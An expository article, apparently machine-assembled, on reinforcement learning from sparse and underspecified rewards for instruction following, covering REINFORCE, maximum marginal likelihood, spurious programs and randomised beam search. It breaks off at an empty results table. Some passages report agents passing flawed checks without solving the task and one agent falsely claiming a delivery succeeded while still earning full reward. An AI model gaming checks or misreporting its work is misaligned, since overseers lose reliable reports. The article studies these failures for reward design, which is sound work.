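# Learning to follow natural-language instructions from sparse and underspecified rewards

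## An instruction, a sequence of actions and one reward at the end

Instruction following is the task of turning a request in ordinary language into actions. The request might be directions through a maze, a question about a table of medal counts, or an order to repair a web server. A computer system can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which it makes an attempt, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its settings to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The problem is hard when the system receives only one score, after the last action, that records only success or failure, and nobody shows it which actions were right.

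*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes such rewards as sparse and underspecified. A reward is sparse when only a few of the possible action sequences earn anything. It is underspecified when it does not distinguish purposeful success from accidental success, so a sequence can earn the full reward without doing what the instruction means.

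Their examples were small mazes and questions about tables, but developers now train language-model agents in much the same way. In *ClawGym II* (2026), each task gives the agent a user's instruction and an isolated environment. The agent searches, edits files and runs commands over many turns, and its reward depends on the final state of the workspace. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, call reinforcement learning the dominant approach to this stage of training. The runs are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

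### The setting in symbols

Write $x$ for the instruction and $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ for the trajectory, the full sequence of actions that the agent produces in response. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible trajectory a probability; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. The policy chooses one action at a time, so the probability of a trajectory is a product:

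$$\pi_\theta(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The terminal reward $R(a)$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agarwal and colleagues compute it from side information, such as the coordinates of the goal or the correct answer to a question. They write $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for the set of all possible trajectories and $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$ for the set of those with $R(a) = 1$. We add a third set, $\mathcal{F}(x)$, for the trajectories that carry out the meaning of the instruction. The learner never observes $\mathcal{F}(x)$, only whether the trajectories it tries belong to $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$.

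The reward is sparse when $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$ is a tiny part of $\mathcal{A}(x)$, and underspecified when $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$ includes trajectories outside $\mathcal{F}(x)$. These trajectories are called spurious. Sparsity in practice also depends on the initial policy, since one that already puts most of its probability on successful trajectories will receive reward often, even if few such trajectories exist. The final test gives the policy one attempt at each of a set of new instructions.

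### From expected reward to an update

Training should raise the average reward, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is just the probability of success:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, R(a)$$

To find out how to change $\theta$, take the gradient, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities change:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{a} R(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

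This sum runs over every possible trajectory, far too many to list, and it is not yet an average that the agent could estimate by sampling from its own policy. An identity from calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, turns it into one:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\,\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives the form that programs use:

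$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, R(a) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\Big]$$

The agent samples some trajectories, multiplies each one's gradient by its reward, and averages the results. If the environment returns observations between actions, the policy also conditions on them. The probabilities of these observations are part of the trajectory's probability, but they drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The agent therefore does not need a model of the environment.

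The method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The paper includes an episodic version, with a single reward at the end of a fixed number of steps. Williams proved that if every parameter has the same learning rate, the average update in this version equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward.

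The last formula has two weaknesses. First, $R(a)$ is outside the sum, so every action in a successful trajectory gets the same weight, even a mistake that a later action had to undo. Williams found the episodic version especially slow and attributed this to its "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Second, a failed trajectory contributes zero, so if every attempt in a batch fails, the estimated gradient is zero and the policy does not change.

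Williams's general formula allows subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward, so that the multiplier becomes $R(a) - b$. The average update stays the same, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the extra term $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ therefore equals $b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. With a positive baseline, a failure lowers the probability of what the agent just did, but it does not show which of the many alternatives would have worked. If the baseline is the batch's average reward, a batch of failures produces no update. Yao and colleagues use a variant of this scheme for their agents. They run eight attempts per task, rescale the rewards around the group's average, and apply each attempt's rescaled reward to all of its tokens.

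### "Right Up Up Right"

The reward in Agarwal and colleagues' maze is both sparse and ambiguous. A blind agent receives the text "Right Up Up Right", moves about a grid, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. The route "Right Up Up Right" follows the text, but "Up Right Right Up" and "Left Right Right Up Up Right" also reach the goal and earn the same reward.

If an agent makes exactly four moves on a grid without walls, each in one of four directions, there are $4^4 = 256$ possible sequences. If the goal is two squares to the right of the start and two squares up, a sequence ends on the goal only if it contains two rights and two ups, in any order. There are 6 such sequences, and only 1 of them follows the instruction. The counts for longer instructions with equal numbers of rights and ups are as follows.

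| Instruction | Possible sequences | Reach the goal | Follow the instruction | Chance that random moves reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 up | 256 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 43 |
| 4 right, 4 up | 65,536 | 70 | 1 | 1 in 936 |
| 8 right, 8 up | 4,294,967,296 | 12,870 | 1 | about 1 in 334,000 |

With sixteen moves, an agent that starts by choosing moves at random needs about 334,000 attempts on average for its first success, and the chance that this success followed the instruction is 1 in 12,870. Each additional right-and-up pair divides both the chance of success and the share of successes that follow the instruction by roughly four.

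The ambiguity comes from moves that the agent can reorder without changing where it ends up, and from spare moves. If the agent in the small maze has six moves instead of four, 120 of the 4,096 possible sequences end on the goal. Length alone does not make the reward ambiguous. An instruction to move right sixteen times has only one sixteen-move route to its goal, so its reward is extremely sparse but unambiguous.

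Suppose REINFORCE trains a policy on the four-move maze. The policy keeps a separate score for each direction at each step, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and starts with all four directions at one quarter. Three of the six successful routes begin with right and three with up, and the same split holds at every later step. The expected update therefore raises the scores of right and up equally at every step and lowers those of left and down, without favouring the instructed order. Which order the agent comes to favour depends on chance. The first successful route it happens to sample becomes more probable, so the agent samples that route more often and further updates reinforce it.

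### Wish, instruction, reward, policy

To train an agent to carry out a person's wish, somebody words the wish as an instruction, somebody writes a check that converts the result into a reward, and training uses the reward to produce a policy. According to Analytics India Magazine, a DeepMind team distinguished an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"). In learning from instructions, the blueprint has two parts, the instruction and the check, which can disagree. Mismatches can therefore arise between the wish and the instruction, between the instruction and the reward, and between the reward and the policy.

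When an instruction leaves out something that matters, it doesn't fully express what the person wants, and even an agent that follows it exactly has to guess. Yao and colleagues audited collections of synthetic tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line. One of their defect labels covers tasks where a necessary detail is missing and two equally reasonable readings lead to different outputs, only one of which passes.

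Spurious trajectories arise when the check covers less than the instruction, so that an agent can earn the reward without doing everything the instruction asks. This was also the most common defect in the audit. In TMax, a collection of about 14,400 tasks, 40.4% had a check that an agent could pass without solving the task, and only 35.8% had no defect. One task asked for a log-archiving program in C that would run a filter script in a prescribed way and watch a directory for new files. The test checked only for a running process with the right name, output files, and the expected totals, so a program in any other language could have passed. A language model, GPT-5.4, assigned these labels. When Yao and colleagues had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge 120 of the tasks blind, it confirmed 94 of 105 defect verdicts but only 6 of 15 clean verdicts, so the true share of sound tasks may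 well be lower than 35.8%.

A check can also reject a faithful trajectory. Another TMax task required a web server to listen on the address 127.0.0.1:8080, but the test searched the configuration for a pattern that matches "listen 8080" but not the full address. The faithful trajectory therefore earns 0, so some members of $\mathcal{F}(x)$ fall outside $\mathcal{A}^+(x)$.

Automatic consistency tests catch part of this. *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every check to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. This requirement fixes the reward for only those two states, so a separate stage has to assess whether the check captures the instruction. Checks on the final state can also miss whether the agent reported its results truthfully. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task that required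 the agent to deliver audio clips and report accurately on the delivery. In two recorded runs, the tool rejected the delivery. The agent apologized at the end of one run and falsely stated that the clips had arrived at the end of the other, but both runs received the full reward.

During training, a spurious trajectory earns the full reward and raises the success rate just as a faithful one would, but it can fail when the layout changes. For example, a policy that counts the rights and ups in its instruction and then makes all the up moves first reaches the goal for every instruction of this kind on open grids, however long it trains. If a deadly square is then placed on the up-first path, the agent walks into it, even though the instruction still describes a safe route. The agent cannot see the trap, so it can cope with a new maze only by interpreting the text correctly, as Agarwal and Norouzi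 (2019) point out in a blog post with the same title as the paper. In the mazes with traps that Agarwal and colleagues built, an agent trained on a mixture of faithful and spurious routes succeeded in about 100% of training mazes but 69.8% of new ones, while an agent trained on faithful routes alone succeeded in 92.6% of new ones.

Even when the check is perfect, a gap can remain between the reward and what the policy learns from it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known case, a video-game agent whose task was to fetch a coin. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent got past obstacles as skilfully as before but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

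Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for failures in which the model could still do the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. One of their agents earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no points. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields instead of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this.

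A bad check and a bad generalization need different fixes. More varied training helps with a bad generalization when the failure would lower the reward once it happened, as with the apples. It doesn't help with a bad check like the one for the C program, because that test would pass a substitute in another language on any set of logs. To tell the cases apart, one can replay a successful training run and ask whether someone who had read the instruction would approve of it. That person would approve of all the coin agent's runs, but not of the route up, right, right, up.

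Published terminology is not a reliable guide to the distinction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes misgeneralization to an underspecified specification and uses "specification gaming" when the specification is flawed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists underspecification as a frequent cause of misspecified goals, and adds that both kinds of failure can occur in the same system. Agarwal and colleagues use "underspecified" more narrowly than either paper, for a reward that is 1 for some trajectories that do not do what the instruction means.

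### Scoring the result and scoring the steps

A success-or-failure score for the final result is called an outcome reward. A process reward instead scores each step. *VeriGate* (2026) writes the outcome reward as a function $R_{\text{out}}(x, y)$ of the prompt and the whole response, and the process reward as $r_{\text{proc}}(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$, a score for step $t$ given the prompt and the steps before it.

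In the maze, a process reward could give one point for each move that matches the corresponding word. A random first move would earn a point one time in four, so learning could begin immediately. The spurious route up, right, right, up would earn nothing because it differs from "Right Up Up Right" at every step. This reward would remove both the sparseness and the ambiguity, but writing it requires knowing the correct action at each step, which is the annotation that training on final results was meant to avoid.

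Designers of process rewards for harder tasks therefore rely on substitutes, either a second model that estimates the quality of each step or hand-written rules for particular kinds of step. *VeriGate* describes the tradeoff. An outcome reward is reliable and hard to game as long as its check is trustworthy, but it gives no direct information about which steps helped. A learned model gives denser feedback, but it can be biased or badly calibrated, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. Rules have a narrower fault. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) notes that passing a local check establishes only the property that the rule tests, not that the final answer is right.

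*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores outcome and process separately for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. The outcome label is yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out each part. A single merged score wrongly credits the agent for visible effort when the user has ended up with nothing, or wrongly penalizes it for obstacles it could not have removed.

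## 2009 to 2013: feedback from the environment replaces annotated actions

Before 2009, developers who wanted a computer to carry out written instructions could either write the rules of interpretation by hand or train a model on texts paired with their correct actions. Branavan (2012), in *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, blames this dependence on human labour for the failure of earlier systems to scale. Annotation was also difficult in semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a program that a computer can run. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2011), in *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics*, note that annotators had to be proficient in a formal language, which excluded most people.

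In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues replaced annotated actions with a reward. In many applications, a program can carry out its interpretation of an instruction and observe whether it worked, even if nobody has written down the correct actions. They tried this approach on Windows help articles and tutorials for a puzzle game.

### Choosing a command, an object and some words

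One of the help articles begins, "Right click 'My Computer' on the desktop, and click the Manage menu option." The agent had to follow instructions like these in a copy of Windows 2000. Each action has three parts: a command (left-click, right-click, double-click or type), an object on the screen, and the words in the sentence that the action carries out. In this example, the first action should right-click the My Computer icon and the second should left-click Manage. The state $s$ consists of the current screen, the article, the agent's place in the article, and the words the agent has already used in the current sentence.

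The policy is log-linear. It gives each possible action a score and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta \cdot \phi(s,a')}}$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of features (4,438 in the Windows task), and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. Most features are yes-or-no tests, such as whether the object is visible or whether a particular word occurs together with a particular command. Another feature measures how closely the words match the object's label. All articles share the same weights, so what the model learns about "double-click" in one article carries over to the others.

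For each article, the agent samples actions until it reaches the end, receives a reward $r(h)$ for the whole history $h$ of states and actions, and adjusts the weights. With a log-linear policy, the REINFORCE gradient gives a simple update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r(h) \sum_t \Big[\phi(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{a'} \pi_\theta(a' \mid s_t)\,\phi(s_t,a')\Big]$$

The bracket contains the features of the chosen action minus the average features of the actions the policy might have chosen. A positive reward therefore raises the weights of the features that set the chosen action apart, and a negative reward lowers them. Both environment rewards in these experiments could be negative, so the agent also learned from failures.

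Interacting with Windows was slow, so Branavan and colleagues used two techniques to learn more from each run. They repeated the update on each part of the history that ran from an intermediate step to the end, using that part's own reward. They also constructed alternative histories with the same clicks but different words attached to them, and weighted each by its probability relative to that of the sampled history. The algorithm can still settle on a local optimum, a set of parameters that no small change improves.

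### Supervised learning as a special case

The same algorithm covers training on annotated actions. Suppose that each document $d$ comes with its correct history $h_d$, that the environment is deterministic, and that the reward is 1 if the agent's history matches the annotation and 0 otherwise. All but one of the terms in the expected reward then vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(h)] = \sum_h r(h)\, p(h \mid \theta) = p(h_d \mid \theta)$$

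Raising the expected reward now means raising the probability of the annotated history, which is also the aim of maximum-likelihood training, the usual supervised method. The two objectives have the same optimum for a single document. They differ slightly over several documents because maximum likelihood multiplies the documents' probabilities while expected reward averages them, so documents that the policy already handles well have more influence on the average.

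This result let Branavan and colleagues mix annotated and unannotated documents in one training run by changing only the reward. It also shows how much an annotation helps. The agent had about 27 choices at each step and an article needed about ten actions, so there were $27^{10}$, or roughly 200 trillion, possible sequences, far too many for an untrained agent to find the annotated one by chance. A program that has the annotation can instead compute the gradient of $p(h_d \mid \theta)$ directly. Without the annotation, the agent needs a reward that it can earn more easily.

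### Two rewards from the environment

For the help articles, the obvious reward was whether the computer problem had gone away, but checking this automatically was a hard engineering problem. Branavan and colleagues instead checked whether the agent could continue from each sentence to the next. At least one word of every sentence had to match the name of an object then on the screen, with some tolerance for spelling. If no word matched, the agent had presumably gone wrong earlier, and the history earned −1. Branavan compares this to how people following a manual notice a mistake when the next instruction mentions something they cannot see.

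If the words matched, the reward was positive. It rose with the share of words the agent had linked to commands, to discourage skipping text, and fell with the number of actions, to discourage needless clicks.

Branavan and colleagues acknowledge that this check misses some wrong sequences, because a word can match an object by accident. Suppose an article asks the reader to open the properties of one network connection and then click the General tab. An agent that opens the properties of the wrong connection will also find a General tab, so it passes the check and then changes the wrong settings. The check can also miss mistakes in following the last sentence, because no later sentence exposes them. The bonus for using words has a similar problem, because the agent receives it even if it links the words to the wrong command.

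In the puzzle game, Crossblock, completion was easy to check. The player clears a grid of squares by drawing horizontal or vertical lines. Each line must cross an exact number of squares, from two to seven depending on the puzzle. The tutorials describe the lines in phrases such as "the bottom four from the second column from the left". The agent received a reward of −1 if it reached a position from which it could no longer solve the puzzle. If it solved the puzzle, it received a positive reward proportional to the share of words it had linked to moves.

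### How close the rewards came to annotation

Branavan and colleagues used 128 help articles, 40 of them for testing, and 50 puzzles, which they split in five different ways into 40 for training and 10 for testing. They counted an action as correct only if it matched a manually written solution, and a document as correct only if all its actions did. In the mixed condition, 20 of the 70 training articles and 10 of the 40 training puzzles had annotations.

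| Training signal | Windows actions | Windows articles | Crossblock actions | Crossblock puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random commands or moves) | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| None (always left-click) | 0.287 | 0.100 | – | – |
| Environment reward only | 0.647 | 0.375 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| Environment reward and some annotations | 0.723 | 0.475 | 0.575 | 0.523 |
| Annotations for all training documents | 0.756 | 0.525 | 0.632 | 0.630 |

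Without annotated actions, the agent completed 15 of the 40 test articles, while the fully supervised version completed 21. Annotating 20 articles closed about 70% of the gap in action accuracy between the two.

In both Windows and Crossblock, the agent trained on the environment reward completed about 72% as many documents as the fully supervised agent, even though the completion check was exact in Crossblock and only rough in Windows. The tasks differ in too many ways for this to be a fair test of the two rewards, but it suggests that an exact check was not enough to match full supervision.

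Neither reward was very sparse. In Windows, the agent could get a positive score without completing the task. In Crossblock, random valid moves reproduced the whole written solution for about one puzzle in nine, so even an untrained agent would probably succeed sometimes.

### Solving the puzzle without reading

Every Crossblock puzzle has the same goal, an empty grid, regardless of the tutorial text, so Branavan and colleagues could train a variant of the model that had no access to the text. This variant solved 34% of the puzzles.

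An agent that never read the text solved 34% of the grids and the full model solved 45.3%, which they took as evidence that the text helped. But random moves solved 11.1%, so the agent without the text achieved about two thirds of the full model's improvement over chance. This comparison may understate the value of the text, because the 11.1% and 45.3% count only solutions that match the written one, while the 34% may count every cleared grid.

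The no-text variant also shows that replaying an agent's actions can't always reveal whether it followed the instruction. This variant may clear a grid with exactly the moves the tutorial prescribes. That trajectory matches the text, so it is not spurious, but the policy would have made the same moves with any other text. When every instruction has the same goal, a completion reward encourages an agent to use the text only to the extent that it makes the goal easier to reach.

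In the puzzles it solved correctly, the full model matched only 68.6% of the words to the right move when trained on the environment reward, compared with 86.9% when trained with full annotation.

In Crossblock the check was reliable, but the agent could often succeed without reading. The Windows agent had to read, because the help article was the only definition of its task, but the check there was unreliable. Branavan later made a similar comparison with the strategy game Civilization II, which an agent can also win without its manual. The version that used the manual did significantly better than a strong version without text.

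### Learning from answers and final positions

Research on semantic parsing was making a similar shift. Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a parser to turn questions about US geography into database queries in *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (2010). For "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", the parser received +1 if its query returned New Mexico and −1 otherwise. A person could give this feedback without knowing the query language, but in the experiment a program gave it, using answers that the researchers had obtained by running annotated queries.

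The better of the two algorithms stores a query that earns +1 and trains the parser to rank it above every other query for the same question. It answered 73.2% of new questions correctly, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on 250 annotated queries. If a wrong query happens to return the right answer, the parser learns to rank the right query below it. Such wrong queries are called spurious programs, and later researchers studied them directly.

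Liang and colleagues also used the correct answer as their signal, but they did not commit to a single query. They raised the total probability of all the queries $z$ that return the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \sum_{z \,:\, z \text{ returns } y} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

This is maximum marginal likelihood (MML). Its gradient moves the weights towards the features of the queries that return the right answer, each in proportion to its current probability, and away from the average features of all candidates.

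The parser built candidate queries piece by piece, keeping at most the 100 highest-scoring partial queries for each stretch of the sentence. A question contributed to learning if any final candidate gave the right answer, whereas Clarke and colleagues' method required the top-scoring query to be right, so their parser had to be fairly good before it could learn. Liang and colleagues started with all weights at zero but supplied a list of which words could stand for which database terms. They write that the search would have been hopelessly intractable without a list of this kind.

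With the shorter of two word lists, their parser answered 84.0% of Clarke and colleagues' test questions, more than Clarke and colleagues' parser did even with annotated queries. The two systems also used different query languages and features, so MML does not explain the whole difference.

Liang and colleagues recognized that a wrong query can return the correct answer, and that their parser had no signal to distinguish queries with the same answer. The problem was severe in a second dataset of questions about job postings. Nearly half the annotated queries matched no jobs, and for those questions any other query that matched no jobs would also have counted as correct.

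They dealt with this by filling the database with 100 invented jobs and giving each job each possible attribute value, such as a particular employer or programming language, with probability 0.8. A query for jobs at IBM and a query for jobs that use Java agree about a given job if both include it or both leave it out, which has probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The probability that they agree about all 100 jobs is $0.68^{100}$, about 2 in $10^{17}$. The database was unrealistic, since one job could have several employers, but a wrong query was now very unlikely to return the right answer.

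Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013), in *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, trained a semantic parser to follow navigation instructions and credited Branavan and colleagues' reinforcement learning as an inspiration. Their parser translates a sentence such as "move forward twice to the chair" into a logical form, a precise statement of its meaning, which a separate program carries out on a map. The training signal is a function that returns 1 for a valid sequence of actions and 0 for any other. They compared a strict version, which required the agent to reproduce a recorded path exactly, with a loose one, which checked only the agent's final position and the direction it faced.

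On a standard set of instructions, the agent carried out 64.25% of single sentences correctly after training on final states, almost as many as the 65.28% after training on full paths. Many sentences were as simple as "turn left", which probably helped, since a short instruction leaves few other sensible ways to reach the same end state.

Artzi and Zettlemoyer describe even the strict signal as highly ambiguous, because many logical forms produce the same movements. To measure how often the parser had recovered the intended meaning, they annotated 105 test sentences from a cleaned-up version of the data. After training on final states, the agent carried out 77.6% of the test sentences correctly, but only 44% of the logical forms matched the annotation exactly.

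They attribute the gap partly to redundancy in the instructions. If the chair is two steps ahead, a parser that ignores "to the chair" still sends the agent to the right place. The parser will fail only on a map where the chair matters. Training on full paths raised the share of exact matches to 51%, but correct execution rose by only one point. The 44% figure had a standard deviation of about six points across five runs, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

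## 2015 to 2017: programs that give the right answer for the wrong reason

The word list in Liang and colleagues' parser limited which queries it could build, and therefore how many wrong queries could return the right answer. Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, worked without such a list. Their dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers wrote the questions from prompts, such as one asking for a question that requires calculation. Other workers answered them, and Pasupat and Liang kept an answer only if at least two workers agreed on it. The test tables do not appear in training, so the parser must handle column names that were not in its training data.

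Questions often don't mention everything a program needs to answer them. For example, "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" doesn't mention the table's Country column, but a program needs that column to find the rows for Greece. Pasupat and Liang therefore let their parser use any column and any of its operations in a program, even if the question didn't mention them, and trained the parser with MML.

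The parser answered 37.1% of the test questions correctly. For 76.6% of them, at least one of its candidate programs returned the right answer, but many of these candidates were spurious. If the answer is 2, for example, a program can return it by counting rows that happen to share an irrelevant property. Pasupat and Liang tried to write correct programs by hand for 200 random questions, and the parser had generated the handwritten program for only 53.5% of them.

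In another experiment, they allowed an operation only if the question contained a typical word for it, such as "how many" for counting. The share of development questions with a candidate program that returned the right answer fell from 76.7% to 59.4%, but accuracy stayed at about 37%. They attribute the drop to losing semantically incorrect programs.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, illustrate the problem with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and a table of race results, shown here without its column of events:

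| Venue | Position | Time | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2nd | 47.12 | 2001 |
| Finland | 1st | 46.69 | 2003 |
| Germany | 11th | 46.62 | 2005 |
| Thailand | 1st | 182.05 | 2007 |
| China | 7th | 180.32 | 2008 |

The answer is Thailand. A correct program selects the rows with position 1st and returns the venue of the last one. One spurious program returns the venue of the first-place row with the longest time. Another subtracts one from the year in the last row, which gives 2007, and returns the venue for that year. Even with a limit on program size, Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 25,000 programs per training question that return the right answer. Some of these are correct, because many programs can express the same meaning. For the questions they annotated by hand, an average of about 3,000 programs were equivalent to the correct one.

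### Why short programs get a head start

In *From Language to Programs* (2017), Guu, Pasupat and colleagues studied how spurious programs come to dominate training. They used SCONE, a dataset from *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* (2016) with three small worlds. The instructions describe pouring, draining and mixing coloured chemicals in Alchemy; adding, removing and swapping shapes in Tangrams; and people in coloured shirts and hats moving about a row of ten positions in Scene. Each example has five instructions in sequence, and later ones often refer to earlier ones, as in "he moves back". The parser receives a reward of 1 if its program turns the starting state into the recorded final state.

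One instruction in Scene has a man in a yellow hat move to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program moves the person in the yellow hat to the left of the person in the blue shirt. A spurious program moves the person in the red shirt to position 1. It reaches the same state because the man in the yellow hat also wears a red shirt, and position 1 is the place to the left of the woman.

Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that reach the right final state, almost all of them spurious. There are so many because a program can identify the same person by position, shirt or hat and describe the destination in several ways, and these choices multiply with each action. If there are 40 ways to write one move, there are 1,600 ways to write two. Reaching the right final state was still rare, since Scene alone has more than $10^{15}$ well-formed programs.

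The parser writes a program one token at a time, so a program is a trajectory and each token is an action. In Guu and colleagues' notation, the correct program above has six tokens (yellow, hasHat, blue, hasShirt, leftOf, move) and the spurious one has four (red, hasShirt, 1, move). An untrained policy that chose evenly among ten tokens at each step would produce the spurious program with probability 1 in 10,000 and the correct program with probability 1 in 1,000,000, a hundredfold difference due only to length.

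Training then enlarges the advantage, because the policy also guides the search for successful programs. If the correct program has a probability of 0.001, a batch of 32 samples contains it about 3% of the time. In the other batches, the update raises the probability of whichever spurious programs the search has found, so the search becomes more likely to find them again and less likely to find the correct one.

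Suhr and Artzi (2018), in *Situated Mapping of Sequential Instructions to Actions with Single-step Reward Observation*, observed a similar loop with single actions. Their agent carried out the Alchemy instructions by removing and adding units of chemical one at a time, and the first steps of a good sequence usually required only removal. Early in training, adding a unit almost always lowered the reward, so the policy learned to avoid adding. By the time the agent had learned the removals and needed to add units, it no longer tried to.

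### How much each program counts in an update

Even a search that found every successful program would leave a problem, because REINFORCE and MML both give more weight to programs that are already probable. Write $p(z)$ for the policy's probability of program $z$, $R(z)$ for its reward of 1 or 0, and $G$ for the total probability of the successful programs for one example. REINFORCE follows the gradient of $G$, which in this notation is

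$$\nabla G = \sum_z R(z)\,p(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$$

MML raises $\log G$. By the chain rule, its gradient is the same sum divided by $G$:

$$\nabla \log G = \frac{\nabla G}{G} = \sum_z R(z)\,\frac{p(z)}{G}\,\nabla \log p(z)$$

Guu and colleagues call the factor that multiplies $R(z)\,\nabla \log p(z)$ the gradient weight, $q(z)$. For a successful program, it is $p(z)$ under REINFORCE and $p(z)/G$ under MML. The weights of an example's successful programs always add up to 1 under MML. Under REINFORCE, they add up to the example's success probability, so an example with a success probability of 0.001 has a total weight of only 0.001. MML therefore learns much more than REINFORCE from examples that the policy rarely gets right.

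*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same relation to language models. It divides the summed gradients of successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, which moves the update from expected reward towards maximum likelihood.

Within a single example, though, MML divides every weight by the same $G$. If a spurious program is a hundred times as probable as the correct one, it gets a hundred times the weight under both methods. Guu and colleagues therefore introduced a smoothed weight:

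$$q_\beta(z) = \frac{p(z)^\beta}{\sum_{z' :\, R(z')=1} p(z')^\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the MML weights, and setting $\beta = 0$ weights every successful program equally. Values in between shrink the advantage of the more probable programs.

Suppose an example has exactly two successful programs, a spurious one with probability 0.10 and a correct one with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the policy keeps a separate score for each program and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. One update then changes a successful program's score in proportion to $q(z) - p(z)\,Q$, where $p(z)$ is the program's probability, $q(z)$ is its weight in the update, and $Q$ is the total weight of the successful programs.

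| Update | Weight, spurious | Weight, correct | Score change, spurious | Score change, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.0009 |
| MML ($\beta = 1$) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.890 | 0.009 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.809 | 0.090 |
| $\beta = 0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.499 |

The ratio between the two probabilities grows whenever the spurious program's score rises faster. In this example, only $\beta = 0$ reduces the ratio from the start. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio grows at first, but once the two programs hold nearly all the probability, the update moves them towards equal shares. REINFORCE and MML never reduce the ratio, and their updates become zero once the two probabilities sum to 1, even if the spurious program holds 99% of the total.

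Equal weights still do not favour the correct program. If the search finds 1,600 successful programs and only one is correct, that one gets 1/1,600 of the weight. Guu and colleagues expect the other training examples to favour it. If several examples mention a yellow hat, the correct program for each looks for a yellow hat, so these programs all push the shared parameters in the same direction. The spurious programs follow no consistent pattern across examples, so their effects may cancel out. Smoothing helps because it leaves the correct programs enough weight for their combined effect to change the parameters.

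### Adding randomness to the search

Guu and colleagues combined the smoothed weights with a new search method. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number $B$ of partial programs, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps the $B$ most probable results. It can find more distinct programs than sampling when the policy gives one program most of the probability. If that probability is 0.9, a batch of 32 samples contains on average only about three of any other program, while a beam of 32 has room for 31 others. However, ordinary beam search always discards improbable beginnings, so it can miss a correct program that starts with one.

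Randomised beam search fills the $B$ places in the beam one at a time. For each place, it takes a random extension from those that remain with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the most probable one. With 32 places and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, about five places at each step go to random choices, so programs with improbable beginnings can stay in the beam.

The full method, RANDOMER, combines this search with the smoothed weights. Guu and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE and with MML using ordinary beam search. They trained on pieces of one or two instructions and tested on full sequences of five. The table shows the percentage of test sequences for which the program reached the correct final state.

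| Method | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
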